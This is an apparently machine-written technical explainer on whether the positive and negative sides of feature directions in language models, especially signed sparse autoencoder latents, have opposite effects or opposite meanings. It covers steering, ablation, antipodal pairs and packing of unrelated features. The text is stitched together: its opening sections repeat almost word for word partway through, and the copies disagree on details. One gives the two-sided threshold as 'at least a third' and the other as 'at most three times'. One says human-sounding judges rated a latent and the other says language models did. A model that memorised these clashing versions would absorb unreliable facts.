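# Testing whether the two sides of a feature direction have opposite effects on a language model's output

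## What the two sides of a feature direction are

A feature direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal states along which some property of the text seems to vary, such as its language, its sentiment, or the sex of the person it describes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, look for these directions because a list of them is easier to inspect than thousands of raw numbers. Every direction has two sides, and some recent methods let both carry information, so that a single direction takes positive and negative values. An obvious way to test how the two sides are related is to push the model's internal state each way and compare the effects on its output. Interpreting the result takes more care, because "opposite" and "positive" can each mean several things.

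### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. At every layer and position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that passes from one layer to the next. Each layer computes two vectors and adds them to this stream. One comes from its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and the other from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls the residual stream a shared communication channel, since components add their results into one vector, so it makes sense to ask in which direction each component's vector points.

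The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write an activation x as

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₚhₚ + remainder

where each h is a feature direction and each α measures how much of that feature is present. A given token involves only a few concepts, so most of the α's should be zero. They need not be positive. In a sentence about a monarch, on this picture, the sign of one coefficient settles whether "king" or "queen" fits.

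Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find candidates. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed vector (the decoder bias) and the d's are learned directions, usually of length one. Training reduces the error between x and x̂, while a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of non-zero values keeps the list sparse. The list is much longer than the activation. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses activations of 2,048 numbers and SAEs of up to 32,768 entries, and makes its main comparisons with about 64 entries non-zero at a time.

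A latent is one entry of the list, made up of its value zᵢ and the direction dᵢ that it writes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model really operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not match one. Zhao points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no amount of training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them, so an SAE's latents are hypotheses about the model's features that other tests have to check.

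### One latent or two for a two-way axis

In most SAEs, the values z cannot be negative, so a latent can add some amount of its direction to the reconstruction or none at all, but it cannot subtract it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the reconstructions as lying in a cone, the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of the learned directions.

Suppose the model represents temperature along one direction d, with hot at one end and cold at the other. A non-negative SAE needs two latents to represent both ends, one with direction d and one with direction −d. Researchers call two non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions an antipodal pair. If their values are z₁ and z₂, their joint contribution is (z₁ − z₂)d, so the pair can reproduce any position on the axis, but it uses two entries for one quantity. A signed latent needs only one entry, whose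 value is positive for hot, negative for cold, and zero when temperature does not come up. Zhu and colleagues argue that the non-negative design fragments concepts that belong together, so their AbsTopK SAE keeps the values that are largest in absolute size, whatever their sign. Wieciech and colleagues built a different signed design, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, and give "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as their motivating case.

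Both arguments start from examples that everyone would recognise as axes. But a latent that can use both sides of a direction doesn't have to use them for opposites. A signed latent that has learned temperature has exactly the same form as one that has learned two unrelated things.

### Pushing along a direction and removing it

Researchers intervene on a direction in two basic ways. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

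x′ = x + αd

A positive α pushes one way, a negative α the other. Ablation takes a latent's contribution out:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

which amounts to setting the latent to zero. One can also set it to some other chosen value. The word "dose" covers both the value to which an experimenter sets a latent and the multiple of the direction that a steering experiment adds.

Zhao notes that if a behaviour disappears when one removes the latent, that suggests the latent was necessary for the behaviour on the inputs tested. If the behaviour appears when one adds the direction, the direction was sufficient in that context. Either edit may also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the output reflects how the model handles that state as much as what the direction does.

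Ablating a signed latent, which means setting it to zero, pushes the activation in a direction that depends on the latent's sign. If the latent is +3, ablation changes the activation by −3d, and if it is −3, ablation changes the activation by +3d. Averaging the effect of ablation over all inputs therefore mixes two opposite interventions.

### What may occupy the two sides

Given a signed latent, or any direction one can push both ways, there are at least three accounts of what it contains.

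The two sides may be opposites, like hot and cold in the temperature example. Zhu and colleagues show a latent that looks like this. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman", and the latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This result is suggestive, but such pairs can only show that the latent responds to the contrast they were built around, not what else activates each side in ordinary text. Wieciech and colleagues found a less expected latent in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, a small open model, with concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. Two judges who did not know what the latent was supposed to contain independently described it in those terms.

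The two sides may instead be a case of unrelated packing, where two features with unrelated meanings share a direction and differ only in sign. For example, a latent might be positive on the names of cities and negative where a writer habitually uses semicolons. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a related kind of autoencoder, shows a similar case, a learned structure that responds on one side to words such as "world", "global" and "international", and on the other to "believe", "think" and "feel".

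A feature may also be one-sided, meaning that the model uses only one side of the direction. Wieciech and colleagues describe a latent that activates just after the marker between two documents, as a new article begins. This has no obvious opposite, and the latent's other side is empty. They counted a latent as one-sided if its peak value on one side was at least ten times its peak on the other, and as two-sided if the weaker peak was at least a third of the stronger. Many latents fall between these two thresholds.

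Some real latents also don't fit any one account clearly. One of the two-sided latents that Wieciech and colleagues selected is positive on sentences about Parent Revolution, a campaign group for education reform, and negative on stock phrases about media companies that Rupert Murdoch owns. The example sentence for the negative side is about an education company of his, so both sides relate to education but are not opposites. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions after seeing the strongest examples for each side, and the researchers warn that they selected these latents and did not blind the reading.

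### Opposite effects and opposite meanings

The two sides of a feature direction can be opposed causally or semantically. They are causally opposed if the tokens that become more likely when the model is pushed one way along the direction become less likely when it is pushed the other way. They are semantically opposed if they stand for concepts that a reader would call opposites. People usually judge meaning mostly by reading the input texts on which each side is active, and judge causal effect by intervening and measuring outputs. For example, the Sign-Consistency Score of Wieciech and colleagues compares the shifts in next-token probabilities under a positive and a negative dose.

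The semicolon example shows how the two sides can have opposite effects without having opposite meanings. Suppose that adding +1 times the direction raises the model's scores for "Paris" and "Lagos" by two points, lowers its scores for the semicolon and the dash by two points, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the effect is linear, adding −1 times the direction lowers the city scores by two points and raises the punctuation scores by two points, even though cities and punctuation marks are not opposites in meaning.

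This also doesn't depend on a contrived choice of tokens. For a small enough push, the effect on any output score is roughly the size of the push multiplied by the slope of that score along the direction. Zhao gives this first-order formula for the latents of an SAE. Reversing the push reverses the sign of the predicted effect for every token, whatever the direction means. Any smooth system will therefore show some opposite effects, and the result is in doubt only for larger pushes, where the approximation breaks down. A large push may, for example, damage the prediction in both directions. Opposite effects at realistic push sizes are therefore informative, but about how the model responds along that direction. Wieciech and colleagues reported that, in trained SAEs, the two pushes moved the output in largely opposite ways, while readers seldom recognised opposites in the texts.

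One-sided features raise a similar problem. In a text where such a feature is active, steering along its direction gives more of the feature and steering against it gives less, and these are opposite effects. But less of a concept is not the same as its opposite. For example, a model steered away from French may write in English or Polish, and neither is the opposite of French. Zhu and colleagues describe setting a latent of a conventional, non-negative SAE to a negative value as suppressing its concept, which doesn't imply that the negative side represents a second concept.

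Semantic opposition can also occur without causal opposition. As Zhao observes of probes (simple classifiers that researchers train on activations), a quantity can correlate with a concept even though the model never uses it. A direction might separate hot texts from cold ones perfectly, yet pushing activations along it might not change the output.

### Which side is positive, and where zero lies

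Calling one side positive is a convention. Replacing d with −d and z with −z doesn't change the product zd, the reconstruction, or anything the model does with it. Wieciech and colleagues list some latents as "negative-only", including one that responds to dialogue from video games. Flipping both signs would make that latent positive-only without changing the model. A non-negative latent doesn't have this ambiguity, because its value is always positive when it is active. For a signed latent, "the negative side" does not imply absence, denial or bad sentiment.

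The location of zero matters more, because it affects what an experiment does. An activation's position along a direction is a number, and its sign depends on which point is chosen as zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* makes this point about steering in general.

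## What the two sides of a feature direction are

A feature direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal states along which some property of the text seems to vary, such as its language, its sentiment, or the sex of the person it describes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, look for these directions because a list of them is easier to inspect than thousands of raw numbers. Every direction has two sides, and some recent methods let both carry information by allowing a single direction to take positive and negative values. An obvious way to test how the two sides are related is to push the model's internal state each way along the direction and compare the effects on its output. Interpreting the result takes more care, because both "opposite" and "positive" can mean several things here.

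### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. At every layer and position, it holds a vector of numbers called the activation. Interpretability researchers often take their activations from the residual stream, the running sum that passes from one layer to the next. Each layer adds two vectors to this stream. One comes from its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and the other from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls the residual stream a shared communication channel. Since components add their results into one vector, it makes sense to ask in which direction each of them writes.

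The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write an activation x as

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₚhₚ + remainder

where each h is a feature direction and each α measures how much of that feature is present. A given token involves only a few concepts, so most of the α's should be zero. They need not be positive. In a sentence about a monarch, on this picture, the sign of one coefficient settles whether "king" or "queen" fits.

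Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find candidates. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed vector (the decoder bias) and the d's are learned directions, usually of length one. Training reduces the error between x and x̂ while keeping the list sparse, using either a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of non-zero values. The list is much longer than the activation. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) used activations of 2,048 numbers and SAEs with up to 32,768 entries, and its main comparisons were made with about 64 entries non-zero at a time.

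A latent is one entry of the list, consisting of its value zᵢ and the direction dᵢ that it writes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes a latent, which is a learned direction, from a feature, which is a concept the model operates on. A latent may or may not match a feature. One reason it may not, according to Zhao, is that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. An SAE's latents are therefore hypotheses about the model's features that other tests have to check.

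### One latent or two for a two-way axis

In most SAEs the values z cannot fall below zero, so a latent can be absent or present to some degree, but it can never add the opposite of its direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the reconstructions as lying in a cone, the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of the learned directions.

Suppose the model represents temperature along one direction d, with hot at one end and cold at the other. A non-negative SAE needs two latents to cover it, one writing d and one writing −d. Two non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions form an antipodal pair. If their values are z₁ and z₂, their joint contribution is (z₁ − z₂)d, so the pair can reproduce any position on the axis, but it uses two entries for one quantity. A signed latent does the same with one entry, which is positive for hot, negative for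 cold, and zero when temperature does not come up. Zhu and colleagues argue that the non-negative design fragments concepts that belong together, so their AbsTopK SAE keeps the values with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative. Wieciech and colleagues built a different signed design, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, with "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as their motivating case.

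Both arguments start from examples that everyone would recognise as axes. However, allowing a latent to use both sides of a direction does not ensure that the two sides are opposites. A signed latent that has learned temperature has exactly the same form as one that has learned two unrelated things.

### Pushing along a direction and removing it

Researchers intervene on a direction in two basic ways. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

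x′ = x + αd

A positive α pushes one way, a negative α the other. Ablation takes a latent's contribution out:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

which amounts to setting the latent to zero. One can also set it to some other value. The word "dose" covers both the value to which an experimenter sets a latent and the multiple of the direction that a steering experiment adds.

Zhao notes that if removing the latent makes a behaviour disappear, this suggests the latent was necessary for the behaviour on the inputs tested. If adding the direction makes the behaviour appear, the direction was sufficient in that context. Either edit may also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the output reflects how the model handles an unusual state as much as what the direction does.

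Ablating a signed latent pushes the activation in opposite directions depending on the latent's sign. Setting the latent to zero changes the activation by −3d if the latent was at +3, and by +3d if the latent was at −3. An average over all inputs therefore mixes two opposite interventions.

### What may occupy the two sides

Given a signed latent, or any direction one can push both ways, there are at least three accounts of what it contains.

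The two sides of a feature direction may be opposites, like hot and cold. Zhu and colleagues show a latent that appears to work this way. They generated pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had "man" and the other "woman", and the latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This is suggestive, but sentence pairs built around a contrast can only show that the latent responds to that contrast, not what else activates each side in ordinary text. Wieciech and colleagues found a latent with a less expected contrast in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, a small open model. It has concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. Two language models acting as blinded judges independently described it in those terms.

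The two sides may instead be a case of unrelated packing, where two features unrelated in meaning share a direction and differ only in sign. For example, a latent could be positive on the names of cities and negative where a writer habitually uses semicolons. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a related kind of autoencoder, shows a similar case in which one learned structure responds on one side to words such as "world", "global" and "international", and on the other to "believe", "think" and "feel".

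A feature may also be one-sided, meaning that the model uses only one side of its direction. Wieciech and colleagues describe a latent that activates just after the marker between two documents, as a new article begins. It is hard to say what the opposite of a new article beginning would be, and the latent's other side is almost unused. They counted a latent as one-sided if its peak value on one sign was at least ten times its peak on the other, and as two-sided if the larger peak was at most three times the smaller. A latent between these thresholds leans heavily to one side but is not confined to it.

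Real cases may not fit any of these accounts neatly. Wieciech and colleagues picked out one two-sided latent that is positive on sentences about Parent Revolution, a campaign group for education reform, and negative on stock phrases about companies that Rupert Murdoch owns. The two sides plausibly come from the same sort of article, but they are not opposites. An AI assistant wrote these descriptions from the strongest examples for each side, and the researchers warn that they selected the latents and did not blind the reading.

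### Opposite effects and opposite meanings

Causal opposition means that tokens made more likely by a push one way along a direction become less likely under a push the other way. Semantic opposition means that the two sides stand for concepts a reader would call opposites. People mostly judge meaning by reading the input texts on which each side is active. They judge causal effect by intervening and measuring outputs, for instance with the Sign-Consistency Score of Wieciech and colleagues, which compares the shifts in next-token probabilities under a positive and a negative push.

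The semicolon example shows how causal opposition can hold without opposition in meaning. Suppose that adding +1 times the direction raises the model's scores for "Paris" and "Lagos" by two points, lowers its scores for the semicolon and the dash by two points, and leaves every other token's score unchanged. If the effect is linear, adding −1 times the direction lowers the scores for the cities and raises the scores for the punctuation by the same amount. The two sides then have opposite effects on the output, even though city names and punctuation marks are not opposites in meaning.

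This does not depend on a contrived choice of tokens. A small enough push changes any output score by roughly the size of the push multiplied by the slope of that score along the direction. Zhao gives this first-order formula for the latents of an SAE. Reversing the push reverses the sign of the predicted effect for every token at once, whatever the direction means. Any smooth system therefore shows some causal opposition, and the result is in doubt only for larger pushes, where the approximation breaks down. A large push may, for example, damage the prediction whichever way it goes. So finding opposite effects with pushes of realistic size is informative, but only about how the model responds along that direction. Wieciech and colleagues reported that, in trained SAEs, pushing in the two directions moved the output in largely opposite ways, while the judges seldom recognised opposites in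 the texts.

One-sided features raise the same problem in another form. When such a feature is active in a text, steering one way strengthens its concept and steering the other way weakens it, so the effects are opposite. But weakening a concept is not the same as producing its contrary. A model steered away from French may write in English or Polish, neither of which is "anti-French". Zhu and colleagues describe setting a latent of a conventional, non-negative SAE to a negative value as suppressing its concept, which doesn't imply that the negative side represents a second concept.

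The two sides of a direction can also be semantically opposite without being causally opposite. Zhao observes that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) can detect a quantity that correlates with a concept even though the model never uses that quantity. For example, a direction might perfectly separate hot texts from cold ones, yet pushing activations along it might not change the output.

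### Which side is positive, and where zero lies

Calling one side positive is a convention. Replacing d with −d and z with −z leaves the product zd, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged. Wieciech and colleagues list some latents as "negative-only", including one that responds to dialogue from video games. Reversing both signs would make that latent positive-only without changing the model. A non-negative latent doesn't have this ambiguity, because its value must be positive when it is active. For a signed latent, "the negative side" doesn't imply absence, denial or bad sentiment.

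The choice of zero point matters more, because it affects what an experiment does. The sign of an activation's position along a direction is meaningful only relative to a reference point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects to the habit of measuring from the origin, the vector of all zeros, because this assumes without justification that a behaviour is absent there. For example, if ordinary texts fall between 5 and 9 along some direction, they are all positive when measured from the origin, so the feature looks one-sided, but they fall on both sides when measured from 7.

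The choice of zero point affects ablation but not steering, since adding 2d moves the activation by the same amount wherever zero is. If the zero point is 7, ablation moves a text at position 9 to 7, which is within the ordinary range. If the zero point is the origin, ablation moves the text to 0, far outside that range, and any damage to the output may come from the size of the move.

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE measures positions from the decoder bias. A second learned quantity, the gate bias, shifts the band of small values that the latent rounds to zero. Wieciech and colleagues show that a band reaching 1 unit up and 3 units down is exactly equivalent to one reaching 2 units each way, once the gate bias shifts by 1. Training therefore determines where "off" lies, which may not be where a human reader would consider the concept neutral.

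### Two senses of "sign-conditioned"

Researchers describe interventions as sign-conditioned in two senses. In one design, the experimenter chooses the sign of the dose regardless of the input. For example, the same text is run through the model once with the latent set to +4 and once with it set to −4. Wieciech and colleagues used this design and based their dose sizes on the positive and negative values each latent reaches. A major advantage is that the text stays the same across the comparison. But the two doses seldom change the activation by equal and opposite amounts. If the latent is already at +3, setting it to +4 changes it by +1, while setting it to −4 changes it by −7. One of the doses may also force the latent to a sign it would never have in that text.

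The other design groups positions by the sign the latent already has. The experimenter removes the latent where it is positive, does the same where it is negative, and compares the effects. Every edit therefore removes a value that the model itself produced. But the texts differ between the two groups, so a difference in effect may be due to the texts.

In some procedures, the input determines where the edit happens, but the experimenter chooses its sign. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested whether SAEs can remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model by setting selected latents to negative values only where those latents were active. A non-negative latent is active only when it is positive, but a signed latent is also active when it is negative, so the same rule, read literally, would apply to texts on both sides.

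The choice of design matters most for one-sided features. An experimenter who groups cases by their existing sign will find few or none on the unused side, which is itself a finding. Choosing the sign of the dose produces an effect on that side regardless, so the experimenter then has to work out whether the model uses that side at all without intervention.

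## Why unrelated features can share one direction with opposite signs

There are good reasons to expect unrelated features to share a direction with opposite signs. A network with more features than dimensions can save space by placing two features on opposite sides of one direction, as long as they seldom occur together. An SAE with too few latents can save space in the same way. How well this works depends on when the features occur and where their directions point, not on what the features mean.

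### Opposite directions in a toy network

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into a layer with fewer dimensions than the list had entries, then reconstruct the list. When the features were sparse, meaning most were zero on any given input, the networks learned to store more features than the layer had dimensions. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Some of the networks stored two features in opposite directions.

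A network can store two features in a single dimension by giving them opposite signs, provided they rarely occur together. Suppose the features have values a and b, each zero or positive. The network can store h = a − b, then recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If one value is 1 and the other is 0, the network recovers both exactly. If both are 1, then h is 0 and the network recovers both as 0. But if each feature is present on one input in a thousand, independently of the other, they occur together on only one input in a million. The network can therefore store a second feature while losing each one on only about one in a thousand of the inputs where it is present.

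Elhage and colleagues also varied how often features occurred together. Features that tended to exclude each other often ended up in opposite directions, while features that tended to occur together ended up closer to perpendicular. The features in these experiments were random numbers with no meaning, so opposite meanings can't explain the result. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, which learn to predict text rather than copy their inputs.

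### Two autoencoders with signed latents

If a language model places features on opposite sides of a direction, a signed latent is a natural way to represent them. Wieciech and colleagues point out that classical sparse coding, from which SAEs descend, allowed negative coefficients, while the usual SAE activation functions do not.

Zhu and colleagues start from a standard algorithm for sparse coding, which takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error and then applies a correction that enforces sparsity. They show that a single round of this algorithm gives the encoder of an SAE, and that three common SAE types (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) correspond to three different sparsity rules. Each rule also requires values to be non-negative, and dropping that requirement from TopK gives AbsTopK.

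Suppose the encoder gives five latents scores of 3, −5, 1, −0.5 and 2, and only two latents may be active (k = 2). TopK keeps the two highest scores, 3 and 2, and discards the −5. AbsTopK keeps the two scores furthest from zero, −5 and 3.

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE decides separately for each latent whether it is active, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. It first measures how far the activation x lies along the latent's direction, starting from the decoder bias b:

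tᵢ = dᵢ · (x − b)

It then computes a gate value πᵢ = αᵢtᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ is a learned positive scale and βᵢ a learned offset, and compares it with two learned thresholds. The latent is positive if πᵢ is above δᵢ⁺, negative if πᵢ is below −δᵢ⁻, and zero in between. A separate formula, with its own learned scale and offset, computes the size of an active latent from tᵢ.

Separating the two steps avoids a common problem in SAEs, where the pressure towards sparsity also shrinks the values that remain active. With thresholds of 2 on each side, scales of 1 and offsets of 0, a position of 1.5 gives a latent value of 0, a position of 3 gives 3, and a position of −5 gives −5. A simpler rule that subtracts the threshold from the magnitude would shrink the last two values to 1 and −3.

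In either design, a feature on the negative side of a latent can only be represented by −d, even if its own direction in the model is somewhat different.

### What it costs to share a direction

Wieciech and colleagues work out how much is lost when one latent serves two features. Let u and v be the directions of the features, each of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero or negative. Suppose the two features are equally common and equally strong, and never occur together. A latent with direction d captures the part of each feature that lies along d, and misses the rest. The average fraction of energy (squared length) that it misses is

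loss = 1 − ½[(u · d)² + (v · d)²]

The best choice of d points along u − v, midway between u and the reverse of v. Each of the two squares then equals (1 − c)/2, so

smallest loss = (1 + c)/2

If the latent points along u and captures as much of v as it can, the same formula gives a loss of (1 − c²)/2.

| Cosine c | Angle between the features | Loss with the best shared direction | Loss with the latent along u |
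|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If two features u and v point in exactly opposite directions, they can share a latent without losing any energy. If they are 120 degrees apart, sharing loses a quarter of the energy, which is still less than the latent would lose by representing only one of them. At a right angle, sharing has no advantage, because a latent that splits its direction between u and v loses exactly as much energy as one that captures u perfectly and ignores v.

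This suggests that packing by the SAE alone would lose much of the features' energy. In Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. Packing two such features would lose at least 45% of their energy, so an SAE with a spare latent would do better to give each feature its own. To lose little energy, packing mostly requires the language model to have already put the two features in opposite directions, as the toy networks did. Wieciech and colleagues add that an SAE with limited width and strong pressure to be sparse may still pack features that are less opposed, despite the greater loss.

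Two unrelated features can share a latent because the language model represents them in opposite directions, or because the SAE has too few latents. Either way, the results of pushing along d would look similar. In the 120-degree case, the shared direction has a cosine of about 0.87 with u and −0.87 with v, so pushing along it adds most of one feature and subtracts most of the other.

### Why training rewards exclusion and ignores meaning

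The calculation assumed that the two features never occur together. If they occur together at equal strength, the activation contains u + v. The shared latent points along u − v, which is at right angles to u + v when the two directions have the same length, so it captures neither feature. Training should therefore tend to pair features that exclude each other. In a toy experiment, Wieciech and colleagues found that the share of pairs that a single latent captured fell gradually as they changed the two features in each pair from mutually exclusive to independent.

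The loss depends only on the features' directions, how often and how strongly each occurs, and how often they occur together. If "hot" and "cold" had the same angle between them and the same pattern of occurrence as city names and semicolons, an SAE would reduce its loss by the same amount by representing either pair as opposite signs of one direction.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, reaches a compatible result by working out what a fully trained dictionary must look like. One of his conditions determines which angles between the latents' directions are stable, given the values that the other latents take while one of them is off. This condition also involves only geometry and co-occurrence. He derives it for an idealised SAE with non-negative latents, so it doesn't directly cover the signed designs.

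Opposites may exclude each other more than other concepts do, in which case a preference for pairing mutually exclusive features should indirectly favour them. This is plausible because a signed latent captures a true two-way axis, such as temperature, with no drawback.

But pairs of sparse features are very often exclusive, as the one-in-a-million example shows, and few of those pairs are opposites. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, and if each feature had one opposite, only 5,000 of those pairs would be opposites. Opposites also appear together fairly often, for example in a text that compares hot countries with cold ones. Unless models place opposites in opposite directions much more reliably than other pairs, most of the pairs available to share a direction will be unrelated.

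The theory doesn't settle how often models do so, but packing of this kind could help explain why the blinded judges seldom recognised opposites.

### Frequent latents that come in opposite pairs

Non-negative SAEs provide evidence that language models use both sides of some directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, tend to form antipodal pairs. The SAE therefore uses two latents to represent one line.

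To measure this, they gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is the direction a latent's encoder reads and d is the direction the latent writes. If both cosines are −0.97, their product is about 0.94. A score near 1 can therefore come from a partner that is nearly opposite in both directions or from a near-duplicate, but the researchers checked for duplicates and found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern appeared in SAEs with JumpReLU and TopK activations, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

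A further experiment suggests that these lines are present in the language model's own activations. Sun and colleagues took the activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part in the space spanned by the dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of latents that activate less often, the new SAE still learned dense latents.

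The pairs of features at opposite ends of these lines vary a good deal. One pair near the output tracks the high and low ends of a single quantity, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In a pair from an early layer, one feature responds to words that carry much of the meaning, and the other responds to proper nouns and to function words such as "the" and "in".

One pair of latents in layer 12 responds to different topics in different documents. In one document, the two latents follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another they follow healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may track which topic is current, whatever the topics are. If so, the two sides have no fixed meanings that could be called opposite or unrelated. They report explaining fewer than half of the dense latents, so these examples may not be typical.

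According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take both signs, such as AbsTopK, as expected if each pair stood in for one signed latent. Their disappearance shows that the second latent was redundant, but not that the two ends of the direction have opposite meanings.

### Why a non-negative SAE splits a frequent variable

Dorrell also explains why frequent variables in particular should produce pairs. He considers data that vary along a single dimension and an SAE that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of its latents. The best solution never needs more than two latents. The variable counts as active when it is above its minimum value. As the penalty approaches zero, the best solution uses one latent if the variable is active less than half the time, and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is active more often.

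Whether an SAE needs one latent or two for a direction depends on where it puts its bias. The penalty grows with each data point's distance from the bias, so the total is smallest when the bias is at the median. Suppose five tokens have positions 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5. The median is 0 and no token lies below it, so one latent is enough. Now suppose the positions are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. The median is 3 and two tokens lie on each side, so a non-negative SAE needs one latent for each side. The total distance is then 9, whereas measuring everything from 0 with a single latent would give 14. This also fits an observation Dorrell takes from Sun and colleagues, that individual dense latents are never active on more than half of the tokens.

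On this account, one latent of the pair represents values above the median and the other represents values below it. For example, a variable that counts how far a token is from the start of its sentence has no natural opposite, but it is above its minimum most of the time, so an ideal non-negative SAE would split it into two latents. An antipodal pair can therefore come from a single graded quantity as well as from two concepts.

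Dorrell's solution leaves out the encoder and uses a different sparsity rule from the SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, so the agreement between their results is encouraging but not exact. His calculation also considers only one variable, so it explains why a direction that is often active gets two latents but doesn't predict when two separate features will share a direction.

### Whether signed SAEs recover the pairs they are built for

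Signed latents can work as intended when the data consist of two-way axes. Wieciech and colleagues generated artificial data from 128 axes in 512 dimensions, each active 5% of the time with a random sign. A Sign-Aware Gated SAE with 128 latents and a non-negative SAE with 256 both reconstructed the data with a mean squared error of about 0.010, compared with 0.013 for a non-negative SAE with 128 latents.

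A more crowded toy problem gave a much worse result. The researchers placed 16 axes in a plane, with one feature on each side of every axis, and trained a signed SAE with 16 latents. They counted a pair as consolidated if a single latent lay close to its axis and had the correct sign for both features. Signed latents could consolidate pairs when only one pair was active at a time, but when two or more were active at once, the SAE consolidated fewer than 5% of them. The best latent for each pair still had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value, so it retained some information about sign.

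A plane is an especially hard case because any point in it is a sum of steps along almost any two axes, so the SAE can't identify which two were active. The 128-axis data had about six axes active at once without the same trouble, which suggests that the problem is crowding rather than simultaneous activity. But those data had fewer axes than dimensions, whereas language models probably have many more features than dimensions. Wieciech and colleagues don't claim that the arrangement of one latent per pair extends to realistic amounts of superposition. If it doesn't, a latent in a real SAE may mix parts of several features on each side.

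Results on real activations don't clearly show that signed SAEs recover pairs of features. Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE of 16,384 latents with a non-negative one of 32,768 at three places in each of two open models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The signed SAE explained nearly as much of the variance or slightly more, with differences between −0.008 and +0.022.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that one signed latent can replace two, because most of the larger SAE's latents on MLP outputs were dead, meaning that they never activated. At similar sparsity, 73% were dead in Pythia-1B and 83% in SmolLM3-3B. Compared with a non-negative SAE of equal width, the signed SAE gained 0.013 to 0.017 on MLP outputs, lost 0.006 to 0.008 on attention outputs, and roughly tied in the residual stream.

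The share of signed latents that were active on both sides often enough to measure also varied, from 4% in one residual-stream SAE to 77% in one trained on MLP outputs. Wieciech and colleagues warn that this share is not definite evidence about meaning, because packing unrelated features into opposite sides of one latent also increases it.

Researchers also disagree about how well AbsTopK reconstructs activations. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four language models and reported lower error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found that AbsTopK had higher error than TopK on real activations. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, the error was 0.177 for AbsTopK and 0.166 for TopK. On the vision model DINOv2, it was 0.235 against 0.217. AbsTopK had clearly lower error on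 their artificial data, 0.318 against 0.447 in the simpler of two versions, but they had generated those data from features with positive and negative values.

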